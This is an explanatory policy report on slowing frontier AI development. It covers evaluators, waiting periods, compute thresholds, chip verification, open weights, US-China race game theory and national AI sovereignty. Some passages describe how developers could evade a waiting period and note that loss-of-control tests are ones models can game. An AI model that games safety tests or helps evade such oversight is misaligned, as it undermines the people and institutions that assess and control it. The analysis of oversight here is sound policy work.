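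The word "embedded" also covers very different arrangements. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September. The value of such a scheme depends partly on which systems the evaluators can open without asking first, whether they can see training as well as finished models, and who can end the contract. Even good terms on all three points leave open who would stop a training run after evaluators report a breach, since the evaluators can't stop it themselves.

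### Speed limits on AI-driven research

The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. Amodei says models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention but may be able to soon. The limit restricts one use of a new model for a fixed time. Researchers may keep using the previous model, and under Anthropic's version they may use the new one for safety and security work.

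How much this slows research depends on how much better the new model is. If it lets a team work 20 per cent faster than the old one did, the team loses about three days of progress, measured at its old pace, during a 14-day wait and 18 days during a 90-day wait. If the new model doubled the team's speed, the losses would be 14 and 90 days. The limit therefore slows research most when AI is accelerating it most, which is when the limit's supporters want it to. With smaller gains, a two-week wait hardly slows research. Amodei presents the 14 days as only a small first step, valuable because a new model cannot be used to work on its successor at once.

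A breach would be hard to see from outside, because it would consist of employees typing requests into a system inside the company. An evaluator would need records of who used the model and for what, and would have to judge whether a piece of work counted as capability research. That is often unclear. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some respects and also more useful to customers.

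A company could evade the limit by describing capability work as safety work. It could also release improvements in small steps, so that no single model was "significantly" more capable than the one before. A law would need to define "significantly" and have someone outside the company apply the definition. One possible remedy is to compare each model with the last one that went through a full waiting period, so that small improvements are counted together.

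### Coordinated pacing

A stronger form of pacing would hold back the model itself. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes two ways Amodei has suggested to do this. Governments could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or they could block models whose safeguards don't match their capabilities. Amodei is open to both but prefers the second, because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. Under a cap on computing power, a careful company would have to slow down as much as a careless one.

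The idea of tying a pause to test results predates this debate. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and pause when a model fails, a process they could coordinate among themselves. Amodei would now give the decision to an official body, and suggests that new legislation could empower the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to say when a pause is warranted.

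Altman and Brockman of OpenAI published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would raise these limits only as safeguards are shown to work. Parekh notes that they name no government role, no waiting period and no enforcement. OpenAI paused some training in September, so it is evidently willing to slow down after an incident, but it is less clear that it would do so when a rival was about to overtake it.

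Legislation could answer both of those questions. It could also remove the legal difficulty Amodei mentioned, presumably that competitors who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law. But legislation cannot supply the missing measurements. An agency that blocks a model because its safety has not kept up with its capability needs some way to compare the two, and for loss of control Cotra's objection applies in full. Until better methods exist, the agency would have to rely on judgement. That may still be better than leaving the judgement to the developer, provided that the law assigns the burden of proof. Poor measurements lead to delay if the developer must show that a model is safe enough, and to release if the agency must show that it is dangerous.

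### Limits on compute

Nobody can yet measure danger well, so some researchers would rather limit something they can count. The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes limits on the total arithmetic used to train a model, measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as one multiplication.

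The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The upper threshold is strict, since some 2025 models that were near the frontier but not at it already exceeded it. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. They chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale a dangerous model would appear, and they think setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

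Chips make such a limit enforceable. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. The agreement prohibits anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Verification then has three parts:

- **Finding existing chips.** Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies combine sales records, mandatory reports, data on electricity use, inspections at short notice and tips from whistleblowers.
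- **Tracking new chips.** Inspectors follow them from the factory, so that smugglers cannot divert them.
- **Checking their use.** Inspectors with continuing physical access establish whether chips are running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones.

Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later replace some of the inspectors, but Scher and colleagues consider remote methods immature. They also reject a voluntary register, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

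The 16-chip rule protects the upper threshold fairly well but the lower one much less. If each H100 sustains about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which is realistic with low-precision arithmetic, 16 of them need roughly two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP but only about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup>. A small group could therefore exceed the lower limit in an ordinary office, and inspectors would have to rely on other evidence.

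Better algorithms would weaken both thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and the 16 chips that anyone may own could then do in a week what now takes them two years. If AI-driven research doubled the pace, to ninefold a year, the same change would take about two years. A compute limit on its own would therefore only delay a given capability, and legislators would have to keep lowering the limit until it reached ordinary computers.

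Export controls are a milder limit that a government can impose without a treaty. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, and Amodei supports three further bills on the subject, according to Mowshowitz. These controls affect what other countries can train but place no limit on American companies, so they address a different concern from that of people who want frontier AI development to slow down.

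### Open-weight models

Audits, evaluators and waiting periods all depend on someone controlling the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the weights, the numbers the model learns in training, which anyone can then copy. Even if the developer deletes the original and a court orders websites to remove it, thousands of copies will still be on private disks. People who hold a copy can also retrain it to remove its safeguards without the developer knowing.

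A company that finds a fault in a model running on its own servers can change the model, restrict it or switch it off for everyone the same day. If it finds the same fault in an open-weight model, it can publish a better version and ask people to use it. Careful users will switch, but anyone who wants to exploit the fault will keep the old version, so any limit on open weights has to take effect before publication.

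The same fact explains why many people value these models. Nobody can take a published model away from a hospital or university, raise its price or suddenly change it. Outside researchers can study it without a company's permission. A ban would remove those benefits for all open-weight models, including the many that pose no serious danger. A more proportionate rule would cover only models whose capabilities exceed a threshold. Some users will remove the safeguards, so testers would have to assume this when they examine such a model.

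A breach of this limit is easy to detect because publication is public, and the publisher can be punished if they are within legal reach. But a fine does not undo the release, so prevention matters much more than it does for a model on a company's servers. The limit could also be defeated if a developer in another country publishes a model of similar capability, or if a thief copies and publishes a closed model's weights. Anthropic gave the security of its weights as one of the main reasons for delaying its next model. A country acting alone can therefore restrict what its own companies publish, but its citizens could still download models that others release.

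The open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B exceed the upper threshold that Scher and colleagues propose, and no agreement could recall them. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and aim to prevent more capable ones.

### An international halt

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose combines the compute thresholds with a ban on research that would make general AI more capable or undermine verification. They admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that without a ban, better algorithms would gradually make the thresholds ineffective. They would still allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

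The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council, and each could verify compliance independently. To check on research, governments would protect whistleblowers and interview the people capable of doing the research. Scher and colleagues put their number in the thousands or tens of thousands. In permitted medium-sized training runs, inspectors would look for methods not on an approved list, because a new method would suggest someone had done forbidden research. Responses to a breach would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to actively disrupting a project.

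The halt would last until it was safe to lift, potentially for decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include a record of solving alignment problems over several years and a consensus that the methods work.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement has drawbacks. It would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, imposing losses on industry and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors. A government could misuse the systems for tracking chips and researchers, although they argue that leaving superintelligence to a handful of people would concentrate power far more. Because chips would still exist, a country that withdrew might build a dangerous model before others could respond. A secret state project might escape detection. A new way of developing AI that needed little computing power would make the thresholds ineffective.

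They judged the plan "technically sufficient" if governments adopted it at once, and Scher and colleagues repeated that judgement in the conference version of July 2026. The condition matters because with each year of delay, there are more chips in more places and the algorithms improve. They acknowledge that the political will does not exist, so they propose starting with measures that build confidence and transparency and adding stricter ones as support grows.

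### Where Amodei and Scher disagree about the facts

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Neither side wants the United States to halt alone. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. Amodei's first reason counts against a halt that rivals don't observe, but it is much weaker against one that everybody can verify. Whether rivals would agree to such a halt is a separate question about strategy.

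Their largest factual disagreement is over how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks that a year or two of extra work on current models could greatly reduce the danger. Scher and colleagues think that even five years might not be enough, and they doubt that AI systems can be trusted to speed up the research. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts his optimism rather than arguing for it, and the September essay does give more reasons to think the extra time would help than to think it would be enough. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully defend their claim about how hard alignment is either.

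They also disagree about whether a warning would arrive in time. Capability thresholds work only if tests reveal a dangerous ability before the model can use it. Scher and colleagues say the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so they want to stop well short of them. Cotra's account of the state of measurement supports their claim about prediction, but it does not show that the danger is close. If the danger is distant, a limit set far below it would mean giving up a great deal.

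The dispute over verification is about what inspectors could detect. Amodei wrote in September that checking compliance across borders would be a serious challenge. Scher and colleagues think chips are scarce and conspicuous enough for intelligence agencies and inspectors to find. Small trials could narrow this disagreement without committing anyone to a halt. For example, two allied governments could each try to locate the other's larger chip clusters from sales records and electricity use, then check their results against the true list.

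An assembly that hears both sides should ask each what evidence would change its mind. Amodei could say what finding would persuade him that developers cannot build AI safely, and Scher could say what would persuade him that five years were enough. If members still disagree after hearing the answers, they may be disagreeing about values, and that disagreement is theirs to settle.

### Sorting the options

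Some limits appear in the table more than once because a company can adopt a weak version now, but a binding version needs a statute or treaty.

| Status | Options | What would defeat them |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Voluntary audits; evaluators by invitation; a 14-day wait; a company delaying its own training or withholding its weights; chip export controls | The company changes its mind, or a competitor does not follow |
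| Dependent on new law | Audits with power to block training; evaluators whom companies cannot dismiss; a 60–90-day wait for all; tests before publication of powerful open weights | Vague definitions, weak enforcement, or developers abroad |
| Dependent on rival states | Worldwide compute thresholds; a shared register of chips; worldwide limits on open weights; an international halt | Secret projects, or a state that refuses or walks out |
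| Dependent on unsolved technical problems | Thresholds for loss-of-control risk; remote checks on how chips are used; compute limits that survive better algorithms | Tests that models can game, tampering, or a method that needs few chips |

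## Testing the claim that restraint means losing to a rival state

An international halt can't work unless rival states join it. Many American officials think milder limits also depend on rivals, because a country that slows its own companies may be overtaken. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Tang call "If we slow down, China wins" the main argument that American laboratories and officials use against binding regulation. Any assembly on the pace of AI development will hear this argument early.

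### The claim and what it assumes

The strongest version of the claim is that even a short slowdown could give an authoritarian government a decisive advantage. The argument holds that AI is starting to speed up AI research, so whoever leads when that process takes off may gain a permanent lead and irreversible military and economic power. The American lead is only a matter of months, and the rival government would not slow down in return and could hide what it was doing. On this view, the extra risk from building quickly is worth accepting to prevent that outcome.

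US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). President Trump similarly said "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

The argument needs four factual beliefs:

1. The American lead is too small to survive a slowdown.
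2. Being ahead, even briefly, brings an advantage that is very large and lasting.
3. China would keep racing if the United States slowed down.
4. If China promised to slow down, it could cheat without anyone noticing in time.

The claim that restraint means losing to a rival state assumes that the country's lead is short, that the rival would not slow down too, and that outsiders could not confirm it if the rival did. The argument weakens if any of these assumptions is false. A country with a long lead can slow down for a while without losing it, even if its rival does not slow down. If the rival would slow down too, and outsiders could confirm it, the length of the lead hardly matters.

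### How large the lead is

Estimates of the performance gap between American and Chinese AI models fell during 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 per cent in May and a record low of 6 per cent in June, compared with an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous twelve months, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which analysts thought could narrow the gap within "weeks", as Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent, though it was published by China Daily, a state-run newspaper.

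Other estimates are in months. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a figure of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Four to nine months is a reasonable range for released models in late 2026.

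A 3 per cent gap and a nine-month gap could both be accurate. When a test becomes easy, all the good models score close to the maximum, so their scores differ little even if one developer is still well ahead. Developers' own comparisons need checking too. Moonshot said that K3 was comparable to the best American models, but Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, countered with a joint assessment by the US and UK governments. Public tests also cover only released models, while the race argument is about the strongest models companies have.

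The usual estimates also measure something slightly different from what matters for pacing, which is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make this point in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*. They separate what China achieves with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. If most Chinese progress were homegrown, a Chinese company could catch up during an American slowdown and then overtake. If most of it came from American models, it would slow too, because there would be fewer new models to learn from. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it probably matters a lot and American companies can do something about it.

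Suppose American companies have a nine-month lead and all Chinese progress is homegrown. If American companies halved their pace for a year, they would lose six months of the lead and keep three. If the lead were four months, the same slowdown would put them two months behind. So whether "if we slow down, China wins" is true depends on the size of the lead, how long and how deep the slowdown is, and where Chinese progress comes from.

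### Two games with different payoffs

The value of a lead determines which of two standard games the governments are playing. Each government chooses whether to pace or race without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how good each outcome is for the government making the choice, and higher numbers are better. The two games differ only in how good it is to race while the rival paces.

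| Own choice | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace (both games) | 4 | 0 |
| Race (stag hunt) | 3 | 2 |
| Race (prisoner's dilemma) | 5 | 2 |

The stag hunt is named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A party of hunters can bring down a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a small but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare to a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he no longer trusts the others to stay.

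In this game, a government that paces scores one point more than it would by racing if its rival also paces (4 instead of 3), but two points fewer if its rival races (0 instead of 2). Because the possible loss is twice the possible gain, pacing is the better choice only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to pace. If *p* is the probability that the rival paces, pacing scores 4*p* on average and racing scores 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), and the two are equal when *p* = 2/3. A government that thinks its rival is equally likely to pace or race will therefore race, even though both governments would be better off if both paced.

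In the prisoner's dilemma, a government does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival paces, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both governments therefore race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each if both had paced. More trust doesn't help, because a government that is certain its rival will pace still does better by racing.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a country's security is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ measures the intensity of the rivalry. If ψ is 1, American capability is 10 and Chinese capability is 8, then American security is 2. If the United States pauses until China reaches 10, American security falls to 0, although American models are as good as before. The formula captures the fear behind the race argument well, but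 it has no term for the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both countries, which is the main reason anyone proposes pacing.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) does account for that danger, and concludes that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", with the same structure as a stag hunt. It also points out that the worse a mutual race would be, the less trust a government needs before pacing makes sense. For example, if a mutual race were worth 1 point instead of 2, a government that paced while its rival raced would be only one point worse off than if it had raced too, and pacing would be the better choice whenever the rival was more than 50 per cent likely to pace.

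Much of this disagreement is about whether a country that won the race alone could control what it had built. A payoff of 5 for racing alone is plausible if it could, but even 3 may be too high if it probably couldn't. Which game the two governments are in therefore depends partly on how hard alignment is, which Amodei and Scher dispute. The governments may also disagree about the payoff. If Washington thinks racing alone is worth 5 and Beijing thinks it is worth 3, Washington will race, and Beijing will race too because it expects Washington to.

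### What verification can change

In the stag hunt, verification helps in two ways. A government that can watch its rival pacing, for instance through inspectors who check its data centres, has more reason to believe that the rival will continue. And if the rival does start racing, an early warning limits the damage. If a government that learns of a breach quickly can resume its own work and end up with 1 instead of 0, the probability of the rival pacing that it needs to justify pacing itself falls from two-thirds to one-half. *The Manhattan Trap* also argues that verification could be far from perfect and still allow cooperation, but for a different reason: a race would be so much worse for both sides than cooperating. It adds that verification might mainly serve to establish some initial trust, which would then grow as each side saw the other keeping to the treaty.

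Verification has to be backed by a penalty to solve the prisoner's dilemma, because each state is still tempted to race even when everyone can see everything. Suppose inspectors catch half of all breaches, and each breach caught leads to sanctions that take three points from the offender. Racing alone then yields 3.5 points on average, less than the 4 from pacing together, so the game becomes a stag hunt. But pacing is the better choice only if the rival is more than 80 per cent likely to pace, which is hard to expect when the two governments distrust each other. The sanctions would also have to do real harm to the offender. People who think a short lead would be decisive expect the winner to become too powerful to punish, so in their view sanctions would not solve the problem.

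### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by the end of 2026

The United States and China had started talking about AI but had not agreed to limit it. They had just held their first AI dialogue when Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington in late September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At the end of the visit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts told CBS that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

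On the Saturday after the summit, Trump said the US would not be "putting on brakes". Asked about cooperating with China on AI, he said "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reported that he also thought working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies. Landemore and Tang note that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington to back an international slowdown.

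In November, Bessent said in New York that the dialogue would also cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow down. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen the following week, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi said that AI must remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

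The incident channel would be useful if, for example, an American model broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and Beijing had to decide within hours whether the intrusion was an attack. It would not show either government how fast the other was developing AI. Amodei applauded the channel and also wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips. These controls make a slowdown safer for the United States because they help preserve its lead. They also give Beijing a reason to suspect that Washington would use any joint limit to keep China in second place.

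None of this shows whether China would slow down. Xi risks little by calling for cooperation, and the country that is behind gains if the one ahead slows first. But Trump has not made an offer that would test Xi's sincerity, so those who say China would never reciprocate are also guessing. A small offer that is easy to withdraw would provide some evidence. For example, each government could ask its leading laboratories to observe the same 14-day wait before using a new model for research, and let the other side's experts examine one laboratory's usage records. If Beijing refused even that, the argument that restraint means losing to China would be stronger.

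### Landemore and Tang's global assembly

Landemore wrote her September essay with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and its first minister of digital affairs. They describe two races, one between companies and one between states, and argue that the race between states gives companies their best excuse to keep racing each other. They consider both races stag hunts, in which the players need assurance more than coercion, so no world authority has to take charge of AI. Assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. When a laboratory engages evaluators to judge it against its own risk thresholds, they can't reassure a rival company, and a rival government would trust them even less. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

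*Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes an existing institution of this general kind, a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly backed by Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. Its organisers launched it in New York in September 2024. The assembly began with climate policy and was due to take up AI in early 2026. The backers named in the paper do not include the United States or China, the two governments that a witness on AI would have to convince.

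The best reason for either government to trust such an assembly is that nobody chooses its members. A lottery among eight billion people makes it hard to fill the assembly with allies, and the people it selects have no shares in the companies and no careers in either government. But Washington might not accept the result, because an assembly of 100 chosen in proportion to population would have about 17 Chinese members and 4 Americans. The organisers would also need Beijing's permission to recruit in China, and American officials would suspect that the Chinese members could not speak freely. Beijing would have its own objection, since it claims Taiwan as its territory and one of the plan's two authors represents Taiwan abroad.

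It is also unclear what assembly members would witness first-hand. They could not tell from visiting a data centre whether its chips were training a forbidden model, and neither government would show them its intelligence, so they would have to rely on inspectors' reports. A hundred laypeople relying on those reports are unlikely to persuade a government that distrusts the inspectors, and a government that trusts them has little need of the assembly. Arms control has worked without a neutral witness, as when American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases under the START treaties on nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues take a similar approach to AI.

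The assembly would be more useful for judging evidence than for supplying it. It could hear inspectors from both sides in public, say whether their accounts were consistent, and make it embarrassing for a government to refuse them access. That would matter most to people in other countries, who have no inspectors of their own and would bear the consequences of a race. The assembly could also say how much risk people outside the two leading countries are willing to accept. These are good reasons to hold a global assembly, but none of them gives Washington or Beijing much assurance about the other. Before recruiting anyone, the organisers could ask both governments which findings would change what they do. If neither can name one, the assembly may still influence public opinion, but it will not keep the two governments cooperating.

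### What citizens can check

A lay group can use public evidence, and help from specialists who disagree with each other, to assess much of the claim that restraint means losing to a rival state. The rest depends on things that only governments or companies know.

| Belief | Public evidence | Hidden evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The lead is short | Tests of released models | Unreleased models, smuggled chips and theft |
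| A lead is decisive | Evidence on how far AI speeds up research, and the history of earlier technological leads | Military uses and plans |
| China would not slow down | Official statements, laws and responses to past offers | Private intentions of leaders |
| Cheating would go unseen | Published inspection plans and the results of trials | What intelligence agencies can detect |

Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who advises Trump on science, alleged in a White House memo that Chinese organisations were stealing US developers' most advanced AI on an "industrial" scale. Citizens can't establish how much China took or how much it helped, but they can work out what would follow if the accusation were true. It would give them a reason to distrust Beijing's promises. It would also suggest that Chinese progress depends on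 American progress, so a slowdown combined with better security might reduce the US lead by less than the race argument assumes. An official who uses the accusation to argue against pacing should be asked about both implications.

The payoffs are partly value judgements, so intelligence reports alone cannot settle them. They depend on how much worse a person thinks it would be for China to lead than for the United States to lead, and how both compare with a world in which nobody controls the most powerful systems. An organiser can ask each member to fill in a blank payoff table with their own numbers. Members who rate racing alone above pacing together can then explain what they think the winner gains, and the others can say how sure they would have to be that China would pace before they would do the same.

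## Finding out how much control a country can have over the AI it uses

Most governments buy AI from companies in the United States and China. They can't decide whether those two countries race each other, but they can decide how much they would lose if a supplier, or the supplier's government, decided to stop supplying it.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* calls it the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The directive gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's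 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that access began to return on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls.

The harm was probably limited, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. But the episode showed that a foreign government can take a model away from every user within hours.

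### Seven layers

A country may control some of the layers an AI service depends on but not others. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) and *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026) map who controls each layer.

| Layer | What control would mean | Who holds it now | Cost of a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Getting enough of them whatever another state decides | American designers, Taiwanese factories, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, Korean memory makers | Out of reach for any single country |
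| Energy and data centres | Enough power and machines at home, under home courts | Many countries have energy; the US has about 75% of AI computing capacity and China 15% | Millions for one service, many billions for an industry |
| Cloud software | Being able to run the system and move it without one supplier's consent | Mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Moderate for one service, very high for a whole economy |
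| Model weights | Holding a copy that nobody can withdraw or alter | US and Chinese companies at the frontier; anyone, for open-weight models | Almost nothing to copy an open model, billions to train a frontier one |
| Training data | Knowing and choosing what the model learned from | Developers, who seldom publish it | Moderate for local additions, high for a full set |
| Skilled people | Staff who can run, test and replace the system | A small number of companies and universities | A team's salaries for one service, many years for a research base |
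| Law | Rules that bind the supplier, with no foreign law overriding them | Each state at home, and the supplier's own state | Cheap to write, harder to enforce in a small market |

Chips are the hardest layer to replace. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips. This is one reason Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) concludes that even the two AI superpowers cannot be fully self-sufficient. But an export ban on chips takes effect slowly, because chips that a government already owns keep running, perhaps for years, whereas a withdrawn online service stops at once. A public service needs to know how many dependencies it has and how quickly losing each one could disrupt it.

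Chatham House thinks energy may give middle powers (countries that can't match the US or China but want a say in AI) their greatest leverage, since data centres need cheap power and use less of it in cool climates.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from providers under US jurisdiction, even when the servers are in Europe. *Sovereign AI* (Belião, 2026) describes France's answer, a certificate called SecNumCloud. A certified provider must have its legal home in the EU, and no non-European shareholder may hold more than 24 per cent. Amazon, Microsoft and Google therefore can't qualify directly, but French companies can, including Bleu, which runs on Microsoft's technology, and S3NS, which runs on Google's. The certificate offers real protection against foreign demands for data, but much less if Microsoft changes its licence terms or stops sending updates.

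A copy of an open-weight model is the cheapest control on the list, and Chatham House considers foreign open models significantly better for public purposes than foreign closed ones. But a government cannot tell from the copy what the developer trained it on. According to Song and colleagues, English makes up nearly half of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, while Arabic makes up less than 1 per cent. A government can train a model further on its own documents, but Belião warns that this may only make the answers sound local. A government that adopts the Chinese Qwen models, for instance, inherits their restrictions on certain topics.

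Skilled people can leave a country, and foreign firms can buy the companies they build. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million, a sale that Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss for the UK.

### What the 2026 assessments recommend

The main assessments of 2026 agree that no ordinary country can control all the layers, and they give similar advice about what to do instead. Tanner and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government lists its dependencies layer by layer, spreads its purchases among suppliers, and writes contracts that let it move its data and software. Song and colleagues, of the Tony Blair Institute, advise governments to decide for each layer whether to control it, steer it through rules and purchasing, or depend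 on others. Belli (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, asks more simply whether a country can still switch providers, impose conditions and adapt the technology.

Chatham House describes four strategies, each with a price:

- **Specialise** in something others need, as the Netherlands does with ASML. This takes large investments and a good guess about what the industry will want.
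- **Align** with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates has with the US. Access is fast, but the country has little room to manoeuvre if its patron's priorities change.
- **Share** costs and bargaining power with other countries, as EU members do. The partners have to trust each other and keep to a common position.
- **Hedge** by combining suppliers, as Japan does. This takes expert staff, and all the suppliers' governments may become suspicious.

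Some of these institutions take money from companies that sell AI or cloud services. Brookings discloses Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC as donors, and its Brussels partner lists several of the same firms. Both say donations did not influence the findings. The Tony Blair Institute has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, a co-founder of Oracle, which sells cloud computing to governments.

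Readers can accept that full independence is out of reach without trusting any of these sources, because anyone can check who makes the chips. Belli, who works at a Brazilian law school, reaches the same conclusion. The funding matters more for Song and colleagues' claim that failing to obtain the best AI is itself one of the greatest threats to sovereignty. That claim amounts to advice to keep buying, and whether the advice is right depends on how much worse the second-best model would be at a particular job. A ministry can test this by giving 500 real questions to a frontier model and an open-weight one, then having its own caseworkers mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

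Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) contrasts a "harder" notion of sovereignty, in which every component is domestic, with a "softer" one, in which a government keeps some control over its dependencies. Most countries cannot afford the harder version, but the softer one can create a false sense of security because vendors still have more bargaining power.

In September, Brookings proposed that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others pool money for computing power and shared models. They would focus on hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where it matters more who operates the AI than what it costs. Brookings acknowledges that the plan would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible funding sources offer tens of billions. Japan's Noetra project, the paper's most promising example, will itself depend on about 27,500 American chips.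 The US government may also object. Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter saying that members of Washington's AI supply-chain alliance could not also join "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations, although it is unclear whether the letter was sent.

### The case for building at scale

*Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada and colleagues, 2026), a fictional account of the next five years, argues that Europe's present efforts are ten to a hundred times too small. In the story, European organisations that switched early to European-only AI have weaker defences and fall victim to a wave of ransomware in 2027. In 2029 the US rations access to frontier AI by country, and American cloud companies halve most of Europe's allocation. In 2031 the US government tries to take control of ASML.

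The argument behind the story is that Europe has little to bargain with when it asks for access, because it has about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power and the US has about 80 per cent. The essay recommends that Europe make itself indispensable, rather than self-sufficient, by building tens of gigawatts of data centres, partly with American companies but under European jurisdiction, and by forming a coalition with countries such as Japan, Canada and the UK.

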